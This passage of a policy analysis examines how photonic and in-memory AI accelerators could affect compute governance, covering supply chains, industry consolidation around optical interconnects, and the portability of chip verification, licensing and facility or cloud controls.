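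In-memory chips would need even less manufacturing capacity. If a memory cell made with an old process takes up one square micrometer and each weight needs two cells, a model with a trillion parameters would cover two square meters, or about 28 wafers. Converters and wiring might multiply that area several times, but it would still be a small order for a chip factory.

Old factories could therefore supply enough photonic chips, if the chips worked. No photonic chip has trained a large model so far, and a design capable of it might need finer electronics than today's prototypes. The processors would also need lasers, packaging, memory and a network. These requirements would keep most countries from building a large photonic cluster on their own, even if they had a suitable factory.

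They would be much less of an obstacle for China. It has many older factories, the world's best optical packaging and a supply of indium phosphide. Its weaknesses are in high-end lasers, silicon photonics manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory. If photonic processors became good enough for frontier AI, American export controls would lose much of their effect on China, their main target, but would still work fairly well against almost everyone else.

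### China's search for other technical paths

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas expects China to look for such a route. He argues that American analysts too readily assume China has to repeat the Western sequence from DUV to EUV lithography. In his view, it is just as likely to invest where export controls are weak or absent, such as in neuromorphic computing and in materials like graphene that could replace silicon. The same reasoning applies to photonic computing, though he doesn't discuss it there.

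Harithas supports his case with precedents such as BYD, which became a leading maker of electric cars without mastering combustion engines. Such cases are persuasive evidence of what Chinese companies can do, but he chose them because they succeeded. Another of his examples weakens his case. In the 1980s, IBM and Bell Labs thought that optical lithography was close to its limits and invested heavily in X-ray lithography. Optical lithography kept improving, and the industry never switched. Companies that bet on photonic processors to replace GPUs could fail in the same way if GPUs keep improving. Harithas concedes that China might make large bets in the wrong places.

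China is investing in photonic computing. In June 2026, a laboratory for photonic computing chips and systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a joint effort with Lightelligence, the company that developed the PACE chip. Lightelligence's shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April 2026.

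The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power", citing its bandwidth, short delays and energy efficiency. But he said researchers would have to overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the chips reached their theoretical performance. According to Jiang, the laboratory will work on chip architectures, optical components, algorithms and ways to integrate photonics with silicon. Most of these are basic requirements for a useful product, so the program looks more like early research than preparation for mass production. Still, it shows that China has a company and a university group able to design such chips, so the United States probably could not control the technology by restricting a few American designers.

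### Concentrated supply under divided control

Sastry and colleagues list a concentrated supply chain among the properties that make compute governable. The supply chain would probably stay concentrated with photonic hardware, at least for systems big enough to train frontier models. But this concentration helps only governments that have authority over the supply chain, or an agreement with those that do.

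The change would weaken American export controls. The United States could still withhold lasers and signal-processing chips, but China could respond by withholding the indium phosphide that many laser makers need. Cignal AI compares the situation to mutually assured destruction and thinks the United States has limited leverage. The Chinese embassy warned of retaliation within a day of the FCC's draft ban. A government that depends on its rival's modules to finish its data centers will also be more careful about imposing new chip controls.

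An agreement between the United States and China would be much less affected. Together with Japan and Taiwan, the two countries have authority over most of the companies that make lasers, wafers, modules and photonic chips. These governments could require the companies to report large orders, and a third country would find it hard to build a big photonic cluster without buying from them. China's licensing system already collects some of the necessary information about users, but China has so far used it for trade bargaining, and there is little sign that it would use the system to limit AI.

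The present balance may not last long. Coherent is doubling its indium phosphide capacity in Texas in 2026 and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Yunnan Germanium, a Chinese competitor of AXT, is spending $28 million to raise its output to 450,000 wafers a year, whereas a leading-edge chip factory costs billions. If new suppliers can enter this cheaply, governments that want to use optical materials to track or restrict AI hardware would have to act within a few years.

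## How GPU and networking companies absorb rival technologies

Whether new hardware brings new suppliers depends partly on what happens to the start-ups that invent it. For a start-up, supplying a part for existing systems is usually cheaper and quicker than selling a complete rival to Nvidia's. Established companies can buy the start-up, license its designs, invest in it or develop their own version. The new technology then reaches the market as part of their products. If photonic computing followed this path, export officials would still be dealing with Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and their manufacturer TSMC.

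Optical interconnects are the clearest example so far.

### Why light is moving closer to the chip

GPUs that work together on a training run exchange data through switches, chips that route traffic between many processors. In an ordinary data center, the nearest switch is in the same rack as the servers, so short copper cables can connect them. According to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, AI data centers put the switch at the end of the row, so the servers need optical fiber to reach it.

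Usually a transceiver plugged into the front of the switch converts between electricity and light. The electrical signal has to cross a circuit board and several connectors to get there. Nvidia puts the loss at up to 22 decibels for a channel that carries 200 gigabits a second. Decibels are logarithmic:

share of signal power that arrives = 10^(−decibels / 10)

With a loss of 22 decibels, only about 0.6% of the power arrives, and extra circuits have to restore the signal. Co-packaged optics put the converter in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path from inches to millimeters. The loss falls to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the power arrives. By Nvidia's figures, each connection then needs as little as 9 watts instead of about 30. Broadcom (2025) claims a similar saving of 70% for its own switch.

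The saving for a whole data center is smaller. Optics & Photonics News' *NVIDIA Looks to Co-Packaged Optics for AI Factories* reports Nvidia's estimate that a large AI site can use 2.4 million transceivers. These would draw 24 megawatts, which can be 10% or more of the site's total power. Making the optics 3.5 times as efficient, as Nvidia promises, would save 17 megawatts, or about 7% of the total. That estimate works out to only 10 watts per transceiver, a third of Nvidia's other figure, so the true saving is uncertain.

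The GPUs still do all the arithmetic, so co-packaged optics don't affect operation counts or a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the score used in US export controls.

### How the big companies got the technology

The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* reports that Nvidia created the optical engines for its silicon photonics switches itself, and notes the optics expertise of Mellanox, a networking company Nvidia bought in 2020. Nvidia announced the switches in March 2025. The Ethernet version entered full production in May 2026, according to Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer*. In November 2026, the cloud company Lambda announced what it called the first large-scale deployment, which connects more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec (Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale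 CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*).

Broadcom also developed co-packaged switches and announced its third generation in October 2025. It said that the new switch was shipping but also that it was sending samples to early customers, so the first volumes were probably small.

In May 2025, AMD announced that it had acquired Enosemi, a start-up that was already helping it develop photonics (AMD, 2025). Enosemi had 16 employees and had raised $150,000 in venture capital, according to New Electronics' *AMD acquires photonics startup Enosemi*.

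Marvell, which designs networking chips and helps cloud companies design their own AI accelerators, spent far more. In December 2025, it agreed to buy the start-up Celestial AI for $3.25 billion in cash and shares, plus up to $2.25 billion more if Celestial met sales targets. Marvell completed the purchase on February 2, 2026 (Marvell, 2026). It plans to package Celestial's optics with customers' accelerators and expects the first revenue in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year (from around August 2027).

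On March 2, 2026, Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which make the lasers. Both agreements are nonexclusive but include large purchase commitments and give Nvidia rights to future production capacity. At the end of the month, Nvidia invested another $2 billion in Marvell.

Marvell then agreed to buy Lumentum itself in a deal that values the laser maker at $115 billion, as Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn* reported on November 2. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2028 if shareholders and regulators approve it. In Europe, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics agreed to buy PICadvanced, a Portuguese photonics designer, as Semiconductor Today's *ST to acquire PICadvanced, expanding its silicon photonics design and development* reported on December 3.

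### Start-ups that turned from computing to networking

Some of the start-ups now selling optical links set out to build AI processors. Lightmatter's founders won an MIT competition in 2017 with a plan for photonic computing, and the company presented a photonic accelerator called Envise in 2020. A year later it introduced Passage, an optical interconnect. TechInsights' *Lightmatter Connects Chiplets Optically* explains that Lightmatter had learned from its work on computing that the links between processors were limiting further gains.

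In 2026 the product menu on Lightmatter's website listed interconnects and lasers but no processor. But the company hasn't given up on photonic computing. It published results from a new photonic processor in 2025, and Lightwave's *Lightmatter's Harris on electrical bottlenecks for scaling AI with optics* describes plans for interconnects, lasers "and eventually compute itself".

Celestial AI also changed direction. In the announcement of its $56 million first funding round, reposted on *Celestial AI*, it described itself as "an AI-accelerator company". By July 2023 it was raising $100 million for optical interconnects (*Celestial AI lands $100M for 'disruptive' optical interconnects*, 2023). Its co-founder Preet Virk later told the Belgian research institute imec that the founders had started the company because data movement, instead of computation, was becoming the limit on AI systems.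 That may be true, although they first described their product as an accelerator.

Optical links are easier to sell than optical processors. A link carries ordinary digital bits, so a model runs exactly as it did before, and noise does no harm unless it changes a bit. Customers can also keep their GPUs and software. A photonic processor has to match the precision of digital arithmetic, and its maker then has to persuade customers to replace equipment that works.

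The change of strategy suggests that photonic processors are further from the market than their inventors once hoped. But it could also help the processors later, because mass production of optical links gives factories practice in making photonic chips, and a company with revenue from networking can afford to keep working on a processor.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Optical links make GPUs more useful, so Nvidia had an obvious reason to adopt them. Groq is a harder test because it sold a rival processor. Its language processing unit (LPU) is a digital inference chip that doesn't need high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

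In December 2025, Groq gave Nvidia a nonexclusive license to its inference technology. Groq's founder, its president and other employees moved to Nvidia, while Groq continued as an independent company under a new chief executive. Groq did not announce a price, but w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq's tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) put the price at $20 billion. By the end of March 2026, Marvell's *NVIDIA AI Ecosystem Expands* (2026), which announced Nvidia's investment in Marvell, listed an LPU next to the GPU among Nvidia's products.

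The LPU avoids the HBM chokepoint, but Nvidia's version will at least come from the company that export officials watch most closely. The license doesn't prevent Groq from offering the technology to others, however, and the different kinds of deal leave established companies with different amounts of control:

| Route | Example | Who can supply the technology afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Marvell and Celestial AI | Marvell |
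| Nonexclusive license | Nvidia and Groq | Nvidia, Groq and any other licensee |
| Investment | Nvidia and Ayar Labs | Ayar Labs, including to Nvidia's rivals |
| In-house development | Nvidia's optical switches | Nvidia and anyone else who develops an equivalent |

Ayar Labs, which makes co-packaged optics, raised $650 million in 2026. It remains independent, but its investors include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Semiconductor Today's *Ayar Labs expands 2026 funding to $650m to scale manufacturing-ready CPO*.

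Groq is also only one case, and its chip uses ordinary digital arithmetic. Whether Nvidia would, or could, take over a photonic processor that made most of its GPUs obsolete is much less certain.

### Fewer suppliers, larger clusters

Absorbing rival technologies has so far strengthened some existing chokepoints. TSMC makes the photonic chips for both Nvidia's and Broadcom's co-packaged switches. Celestial's optics don't have to sit at the edge of a processor, and Marvell says this frees space for more HBM. A government that can restrict TSMC's production and the supply of HBM would therefore keep its influence over these systems. It would not control every part, since one of Nvidia's suppliers is TFC, a Chinese company that packages lasers.

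But better links also allow larger clusters. In slides from 2025, Shainer (2025), who runs Nvidia's networking marketing, showed co-packaged optics connecting about three times as many GPUs for the same amount of optical networking power. The number of processors that a network can connect also depends on how many links each switch has. In a common two-layer design, each lower switch uses half of its links for processors and the other half for upper switches. If every switch has *k* links, then

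maximum number of processors = *k*² / 2

Broadcom's switch carries 102.4 terabits a second, enough for 512 links of 200 gigabits. Two layers of these switches can therefore connect 131,072 processors, which fits Broadcom's claim of more than 100,000. A switch with half the capacity would have 256 such links, and two layers would connect only 32,768 processors. Doubling a switch's capacity thus quadruples the number of processors that two layers can connect.

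Nvidia is also extending the faster network that lets a group of GPUs work almost like one machine. One planned system would join 1,152 GPUs across eight racks this way, compared with 72 in a GB300 rack. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that rack bandwidth should rise from about 130 terabytes a second in the Blackwell generation to more than 1,000 in the Feynman generation, which is due in 2028.

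A developer could get more useful work from the same number of chips by connecting them better. TPP would not reflect this improvement because it measures the arithmetic performance of a single chip.

### Clusters spread over several sites

Optical links already carried data between buildings before co-packaged optics arrived. Switches with co-packaged optics make it easier to build large networks that span multiple sites. When Nvidia launched its switches, it promised to connect "millions of GPUs across sites" (AIwire's *NVIDIA Announces Spectrum-X Photonics, Co-Packaged Optics Networking Switches to Scale AI Factories* (2025)). Its Spectrum-XGS technology can combine several data centers into one coordinated system, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*.

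Link capacity is a bigger obstacle than distance. Light takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber. But if two sites train a trillion-parameter model and exchange a 16-bit update for each parameter, sending those 16 trillion bits would take 20 seconds over a single 800-gigabit link, or 0.2 seconds over a hundred of them.

The leading developers' linked sites would still be large enough to find, but an operator trying to avoid detection could split a 10-megawatt cluster into ten one-megawatt sites, each with cooling like a hospital's. Those sites would need far more fiber capacity than a hospital does, unless the operator used training methods that exchange data less often. Sales records for the switches might also help investigators if the operator bought from a company that cooperated.

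### Companies that remain outside

Nvidia hasn't absorbed all its American competitors. Cloud companies develop custom chips largely to have an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia invests $2 billion in Marvell to deepen NVLink Fusion partnership*. NVLink Fusion lets other companies' chips connect to Nvidia's network, but AMD, Intel and Broadcom have stayed out of it and support a rival standard called UALink, according to TechRadar's *The inference inflection has arrived*.

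Cerebras builds its own systems around processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. Its chips hold their working memory on the wafer, so controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not stop their production. But TSMC manufactures the chips, so controls at the factory would still apply to them. A company's independence from Nvidia is therefore a fairly small problem for American regulators if the company still depends on TSMC and is subject to American law.

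Chinese companies are a much bigger exception. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which appeared in 2025, uses optical modules to link 384 of the company's own AI processors. This lets Huawei make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, although its limited supply of HBM still restricts how many chips it can make.

If a Chinese start-up such as Lightelligence, which developed the PACE chip, built a competitive photonic processor, Huawei could absorb the technology much as Nvidia absorbed Groq's. The chips would then come from a large company that governments already know well, but only the Chinese government would have direct authority over Huawei.

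## Moving on-chip verification and licensing to other accelerators

On-chip mechanisms are more vulnerable to a change of hardware than most other controls, because designers have to build them into each kind of chip. But even a photonic or in-memory accelerator has ordinary digital electronics around it, including a host processor that loads its programs, a controller that operates it, and a network interface that connects it to other machines. Mechanisms that rely only on those parts could move to a new accelerator with little change, though any that depend on how the chip does its arithmetic would be much harder to move.

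### Attestation

Attestation gives an outsider signed evidence of what a device is and which software it runs. It takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and records the matching public key.
2. As the chip starts up, it calculates a hash of its firmware, the low-level code that operates the device. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the code changes at all.
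3. A verifier sends a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign the number together with the hash.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware. The random number shows that the reply is new.

None of this involves multiplying matrices, so a photonic accelerator with a small digital security chip could do it too. Besides its fused-in keys, Nvidia's H100 has a startup process that accepts only signed firmware, so most of what attestation needs already exists. Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers' data. Ansari expects attestation based on such commercial features to be ready soon, but thinks a version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chip still needs research. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Nvidia's early version of attestation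 worked only within a single server, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

Attestation would prove less on an analog chip than on a digital one. The software and the weights largely determine what a digital chip computes, but the output of an analog in-memory chip also depends on the actual conductances of its cells, which vary from chip to chip. A signature could show which weights the controller tried to write, but not exactly what the cells hold.

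### Location verification

Location verification adds a timer to attestation. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the device is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A signal sent through fiber travels about a third slower, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometers.

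The time a chip takes to return a signed reply to a server limits how far away it can be, whatever type of chip it is. If a chip takes an extra millisecond to sign, the maximum distance allowed by the speed of light grows by only 150 kilometers. With several servers, the chip must be within a circle around each server, so it must be where all the circles overlap. A long delay may come from a slow network rather than distance, so the method works best with servers close to where the chips should be.

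To support on-chip verification, a new accelerator would need only a protected key, a little software and a network connection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a 2024 study for a cost of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari cites the same study for a much lower figure, less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance. Even the higher figure is small for a large chip company. Verification works only once a chip is running and connected, so it can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse.

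### Counting operations

A regulator could use the H100's operation counters as evidence only if a new version of the chip stopped its owner from altering the count and signed the total. Ansari considers the counters the cheapest way to meter computation but also the least secure, because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

An in-memory chip could have a similar counter, because its controller has data on the size of each array and how often the chip uses it. A 1,000 by 1,000 array that runs a million times a second performs 10¹² multiplications a second. A regulator would still have to decide how much a noisy multiplication should count compared with a 16-bit one.

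Counting operations stops being meaningful when a physical process performs a whole calculation instead of single multiplications. The resistive-memory chip from Peking University, for example, solves sets of linear equations. A standard digital method needs about ⅔*n*³ operations to solve *n* equations, or 670 million for 1,000 equations. In the analog circuit, the voltages settle at an approximate solution, and there is no sequence of operations to count. A regulator could credit the chip with 670 million operations, but that figure depends on the digital method chosen for comparison, and a different one might need far fewer.

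*Resourced Authority* (2026), which models the governance of AI agents, notes that a compute budget has to be in a unit the hardware can meter, such as operations, tokens or running time. Regulators could use running time, which any chip with a reliable clock can record. But an hour on a chip ten times as fast allows ten times as much computation, so regulators would need a conversion factor for every type of chip.

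Tokens may be a more useful measure for language models. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a trillion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations on digital chips. Regulators could use that figure as the run's digital equivalent even if the model were trained on a photonic processor. The figure would stop being a good guide if the new hardware led developers to very different models or training methods.

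### Licenses that run out

Offline licensing lets a chip work only while it has a valid license. A regulator or manufacturer signs a license that contains an allowance and an expiry date. The chip can check the signature without a network connection, using a public key built into its hardware. The allowance runs down as the chip works, and the owner must get a new license before it is used up. Ansari describes one proposal in which a chip without a valid license would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells access to some processor features in a similar way.

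The 2025 proposal for embedded off-switches would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would check licenses and control a piece of circuitry that the chip can't work without. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

The optical part of a photonic processor has no digital logic to switch off, but a designer could put the blocks in the converters and memory interface, which the processor can't work without. Chips made with older processes have far fewer transistors to spare, so they would probably have to use fewer blocks. Measuring an allowance in days rather than operations would avoid the counting problem.

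Licensing also faces a political obstacle on any hardware. Ansari expects many governments to reject a system that lets another country disable their computers. One proposed remedy would require approval from all or most of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

### A separate processor that watches the accelerator

The extra processor that Aarne and Petrie want to attach to AI chips is part of a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes in overview. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips and erases the secret keys if it detects an intrusion.

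Guarantee processors on different chips would exchange encrypted messages to add up the computation in a training run that used thousands of chips. They could then sign a statement, for instance that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or how the model works. A guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the AI chip unless the owner installed approved firmware every three months.

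The design is easier to transfer than counters inside a GPU because the processor mostly monitors the chip from outside. Petrie and Aarne want it to work with different accelerators, ideally at short notice. They therefore prefer data sources that all accelerators share, such as network traffic and power use, and warn that building the mechanism deep into one chip would make it less portable.

Petrie and Aarne see the network card as a promising place for the processor. Data traveling between servers passes through the card, and operators can replace the card without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon, for example, puts its own network cards in Nvidia's rack-scale systems. Another option is to add the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which all leading accelerators used when Petrie and Aarne wrote. That would not help with chips that hold a model in SRAM or resistive cells.

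Novel hardware would still require changes. Once an in-memory chip has loaded its weights, they no longer pass through the interface, so the guarantee processor would have to record them during loading. The enclosure of a photonic chip might need openings for fiber or laser light. The guarantee processor might also be too slow. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU. If an accelerator were a hundred times as fast as a Blackwell, the same processor could recheck only about one part in 19,000 of its work. Random checks that sparse could still reveal a large discrepancy over a long training run but would easily miss a brief one.

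A start-up with a new accelerator could use an open security design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, instead of inventing its own. Aarne and Petrie explain that it is hard for governments to require competitors to copy a manufacturer's existing security features, because these are often tied to its other proprietary technology. Open designs avoid that problem. A standard processor would also be easier to inspect during production. If inspectors examined one in every thousand processors, and 1,000 had been compromised, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one compromised processor.

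Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the mechanism into all leading accelerators. Older chips without it would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding separate hardware to existing chips could be faster, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. A prototype that monitors power use existed by April 2025, but a year later, according to Ansari, nobody had built the full design or tested it against physical attacks.

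### Checking a training run by repeating it

Inspectors could also check what a developer's chips did by repeating part of the work. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it trained on between saves. An inspector loads a saved copy, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing this in a data center that both sides trust, so the developer's secrets don't leak.

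The verifier then works out how much chip time remains unexplained. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, and inspectors confirm what the chips did during 99% of that time. At 40% of peak speed, the other 240,000 chip-hours would allow about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, well below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. If the chips were ten times as fast as H100s, the same unexplained time could exceed the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the speed of any unfamiliar accelerator before using this method.

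Verifiers can check a digital chip's work by repeating the computation because its rounding errors are predictable. If two identical chips perform the same operations in the same order, they get the same result down to the last bit. But different GPU models may add numbers in a different order, so verifiers already have to allow for small differences in the results.

Analog noise is different each time. Two honest runs that start from the same saved copy will end with different weights, even on the same chip. If each training step adds an independent random error of typical size *s* to a weight, then after *n* steps

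typical total error = *s* × √*n*

After 10,000 steps, the error is 100 times as large as after one. It may be even larger, because an error in one step changes the calculations in later ones. The verifier has to accept differences of this size, which makes it harder to tell an accurate record from a false one.

Repeating shorter stretches of training would reduce the error but require more storage, because the developer would have to save the model more often. At 16 terabytes per full copy of a trillion-parameter model, saving a copy every 10,000 steps in a million-step run would take 1.6 petabytes, and saving one every 100 steps would take 160 petabytes.

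A second analog chip would also have its own flaws, so verifiers might need the original chip or an accurate digital simulation of it. Microsoft's simulation of its optical computer nearly always labeled images the same way as the hardware, but matching labels is a much easier test than matching weights.

Checking individual multiplications might work better. Suppose a developer reports that an accelerator multiplied two matrices, *W* and *X*, and got *Y*. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and test whether

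*W*(*Xr*) = *Yr*

For matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, this check takes 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong *Y* is very unlikely to pass. With analog hardware, the two sides would never match exactly, so the verifier would test whether the difference was within the expected noise. The developer would have to keep a sample of the intermediate results. This approach would suit hybrid systems, where digital logic updates the weights and a verifier could repeat those updates exactly.

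### What carries over

Most of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy that already work, such as cloud billing records and physical inspections, are not features of the chip at all. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most still require research. Ansari's ratings apply to conventional digital chips, and the last column below extends the comparison to novel hardware:

| Mechanism | Readiness on digital chips (Ansari) | Move to novel hardware |
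|---|---|---|
| Attestation of identity and firmware | Near-term with commercial features | Carries over |
| Location verification by timed reply | Near-term in software | Carries over |
| License with an expiry date | Needs research | Carries over through the digital parts |
| License with an allowance of operations | Needs research | Needs a new unit |
| Operation counter | Needs research | Needs redesign; fails where no distinct operations exist |
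| Guarantee processor | Needs research | Monitoring carries over; enclosure and rechecking need redesign |
| Software that recognizes AI training | Works in cooperative clouds | Needs new training data |
| Repeating part of a training run | Needs research | Exact repetition fails; approximate checks need redesign |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative if built into the chip | Carries over, but the limits must change |

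Software that recognizes AI training has reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. It uses signs such as power consumption, network traffic and memory bandwidth. An in-memory chip would produce a different pattern because it doesn't keep fetching its weights.

A small group of chips with fast links only to one another could still serve users, because text needs little bandwidth. Training across many groups would be slow, because sending a 2-terabyte update for a trillion-parameter model would take more than half an hour at 1 gigabyte a second. This limit on fast links works with any accelerator, but the permitted group size depends on chip speed. A group of 128 chips, each as fast as a hundred GPUs, would match the capacity of 12,800 GPUs. Training methods that exchange data less often make such limits less effective on any hardware.

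### Chips from Google and Amazon

Digital accelerators other than GPUs pose few technical problems. TPUs and Trainium chips do ordinary arithmetic, so their designers could add the same keys, counters and license checks that researchers have proposed for GPUs. However, their existing features are less well documented than Nvidia's.

Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes, according to two people cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Amazon's Nitro security system uses network cards to keep customers' virtual machines separate, and Petrie and Aarne regard it as a model for placing a guarantee processor on the network card. It is less clear what could be verified about Amazon's Trainium AI chips using the chips themselves.

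Google and Amazon built these systems to protect their own data centers. Neither would be enough for a foreign government, which would want evidence it could check without trusting the company. The H100's attestation comes closer because outsiders can verify the signature, although they still have to trust Nvidia to have issued the keys properly.

### Location verification in practice

Engineers have tested a basic version of location verification on the H100. Nvidia has since confirmed it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald say it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not say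 whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that owners can't add location checks or offline licensing to existing chips that lack the necessary firmware. Those chips will stay outside these controls for as long as they remain useful. A move to new accelerators could shorten that period if governments required the features before the new chips went on sale.

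The US Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory for exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a product has been diverted. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, so a timed reply would be allowed but not required.

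That flexibility would help the law survive a change of hardware, since the department could accept audits for an accelerator that had no attestation key. But it could let the department settle for audits alone. Rehman objects that the word "periodic" doesn't guarantee surprise visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster originally also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which he acknowledged would be harder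 than checking their location.

Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include the act in the annual defense bill with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

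The act applies to products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. As introduced in May 2025, it defined those products mainly by two export categories, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. Both categories depend on performance, so the act would cover a fast enough TPU or Trainium chip as well as a GPU. It would cover an American photonic processor only if officials could give the processor a performance score that put it in one of those categories. It would not cover a photonic processor that a Chinese company designed, made and sold in China.

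## Controls that do not depend on the type of chip

A government that doesn't want to rewrite its rules for every new chip can regulate the building where the computing takes place, the company that rents out the computers, or the developer and its models. These controls depend less on hardware than an export category does, but each still relies on some assumption about the hardware.

Suppose a developer trains a model on novel hardware that it owns, at a site that draws 5 megawatts. With H100s, the site could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, based on Grok 3's power use. If the whole system were ten times as efficient, it could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is above the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. At a hundred times the efficiency, it could perform more than four times the computation used for Grok 3. The electricity bill would be the same in all three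 cases, and the site would be too small for satellite searches to find reliably.

### Controls on facilities

Five megawatts is roughly the average demand of 4,000 American households. A utility has to plan for a customer of that size, and local officials have to approve any new building or large generator, so the developer can't easily hide the site from them. It can still disguise the site's purpose, because factories and cold-storage warehouses can use as much power. A developer that moved into an empty factory might not need a new grid connection or a building permit.

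Utility records become more useful if operators have to declare their large computing sites. The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires this for environmental reasons. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use every year, whatever chips they contain, although sites used for defense are exempt. The 5-megawatt site would be well above that threshold. A secretive developer could choose not to report, but an official comparing the register with utility records would then find a large electricity customer missing from the register.

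Inspectors who got into the building could measure the hardware's speed without understanding how it works. They could ask the operator to train a standard model for an hour and count the tokens it processed. At the usual six operations per parameter for each token, a site that trained a 10-billion-parameter model at 33 million tokens a second would be performing

6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

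or about 5,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. An operator might run the test slowly on purpose. Inspectors could guard against that by comparing the power the machines drew during the test with the site's usual consumption. The test would also fail if the hardware could train only some unusual kind of model.

A power meter outside a data center shows how much electricity the site uses and how steadily, but not how much computation it gets from that electricity. Network traffic is a poor sign of training, because a training run needs to exchange little data with the outside. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, which a courier could deliver on a few hard drives. Heavy power use with almost no traffic would suggest that the site was not serving customers, but it would not distinguish training from cryptocurrency mining.

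All these controls assume that dangerous amounts of computation need an unusual amount of electricity. That assumption still holds well enough to be useful if the computation needs 5 megawatts, but it would not if 100 kilowatts were enough, and requiring every business that uses that much power to explain why would be very unpopular.

### Controls on cloud computing

Cloud controls rely on the companies that rent out computers, which can identify their customers, report heavy use and refuse service. A rule published in January 2026 requires the final recipient of certain licensed chip exports to China to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

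The United States went much further on November 19, 2026, with the interim final rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

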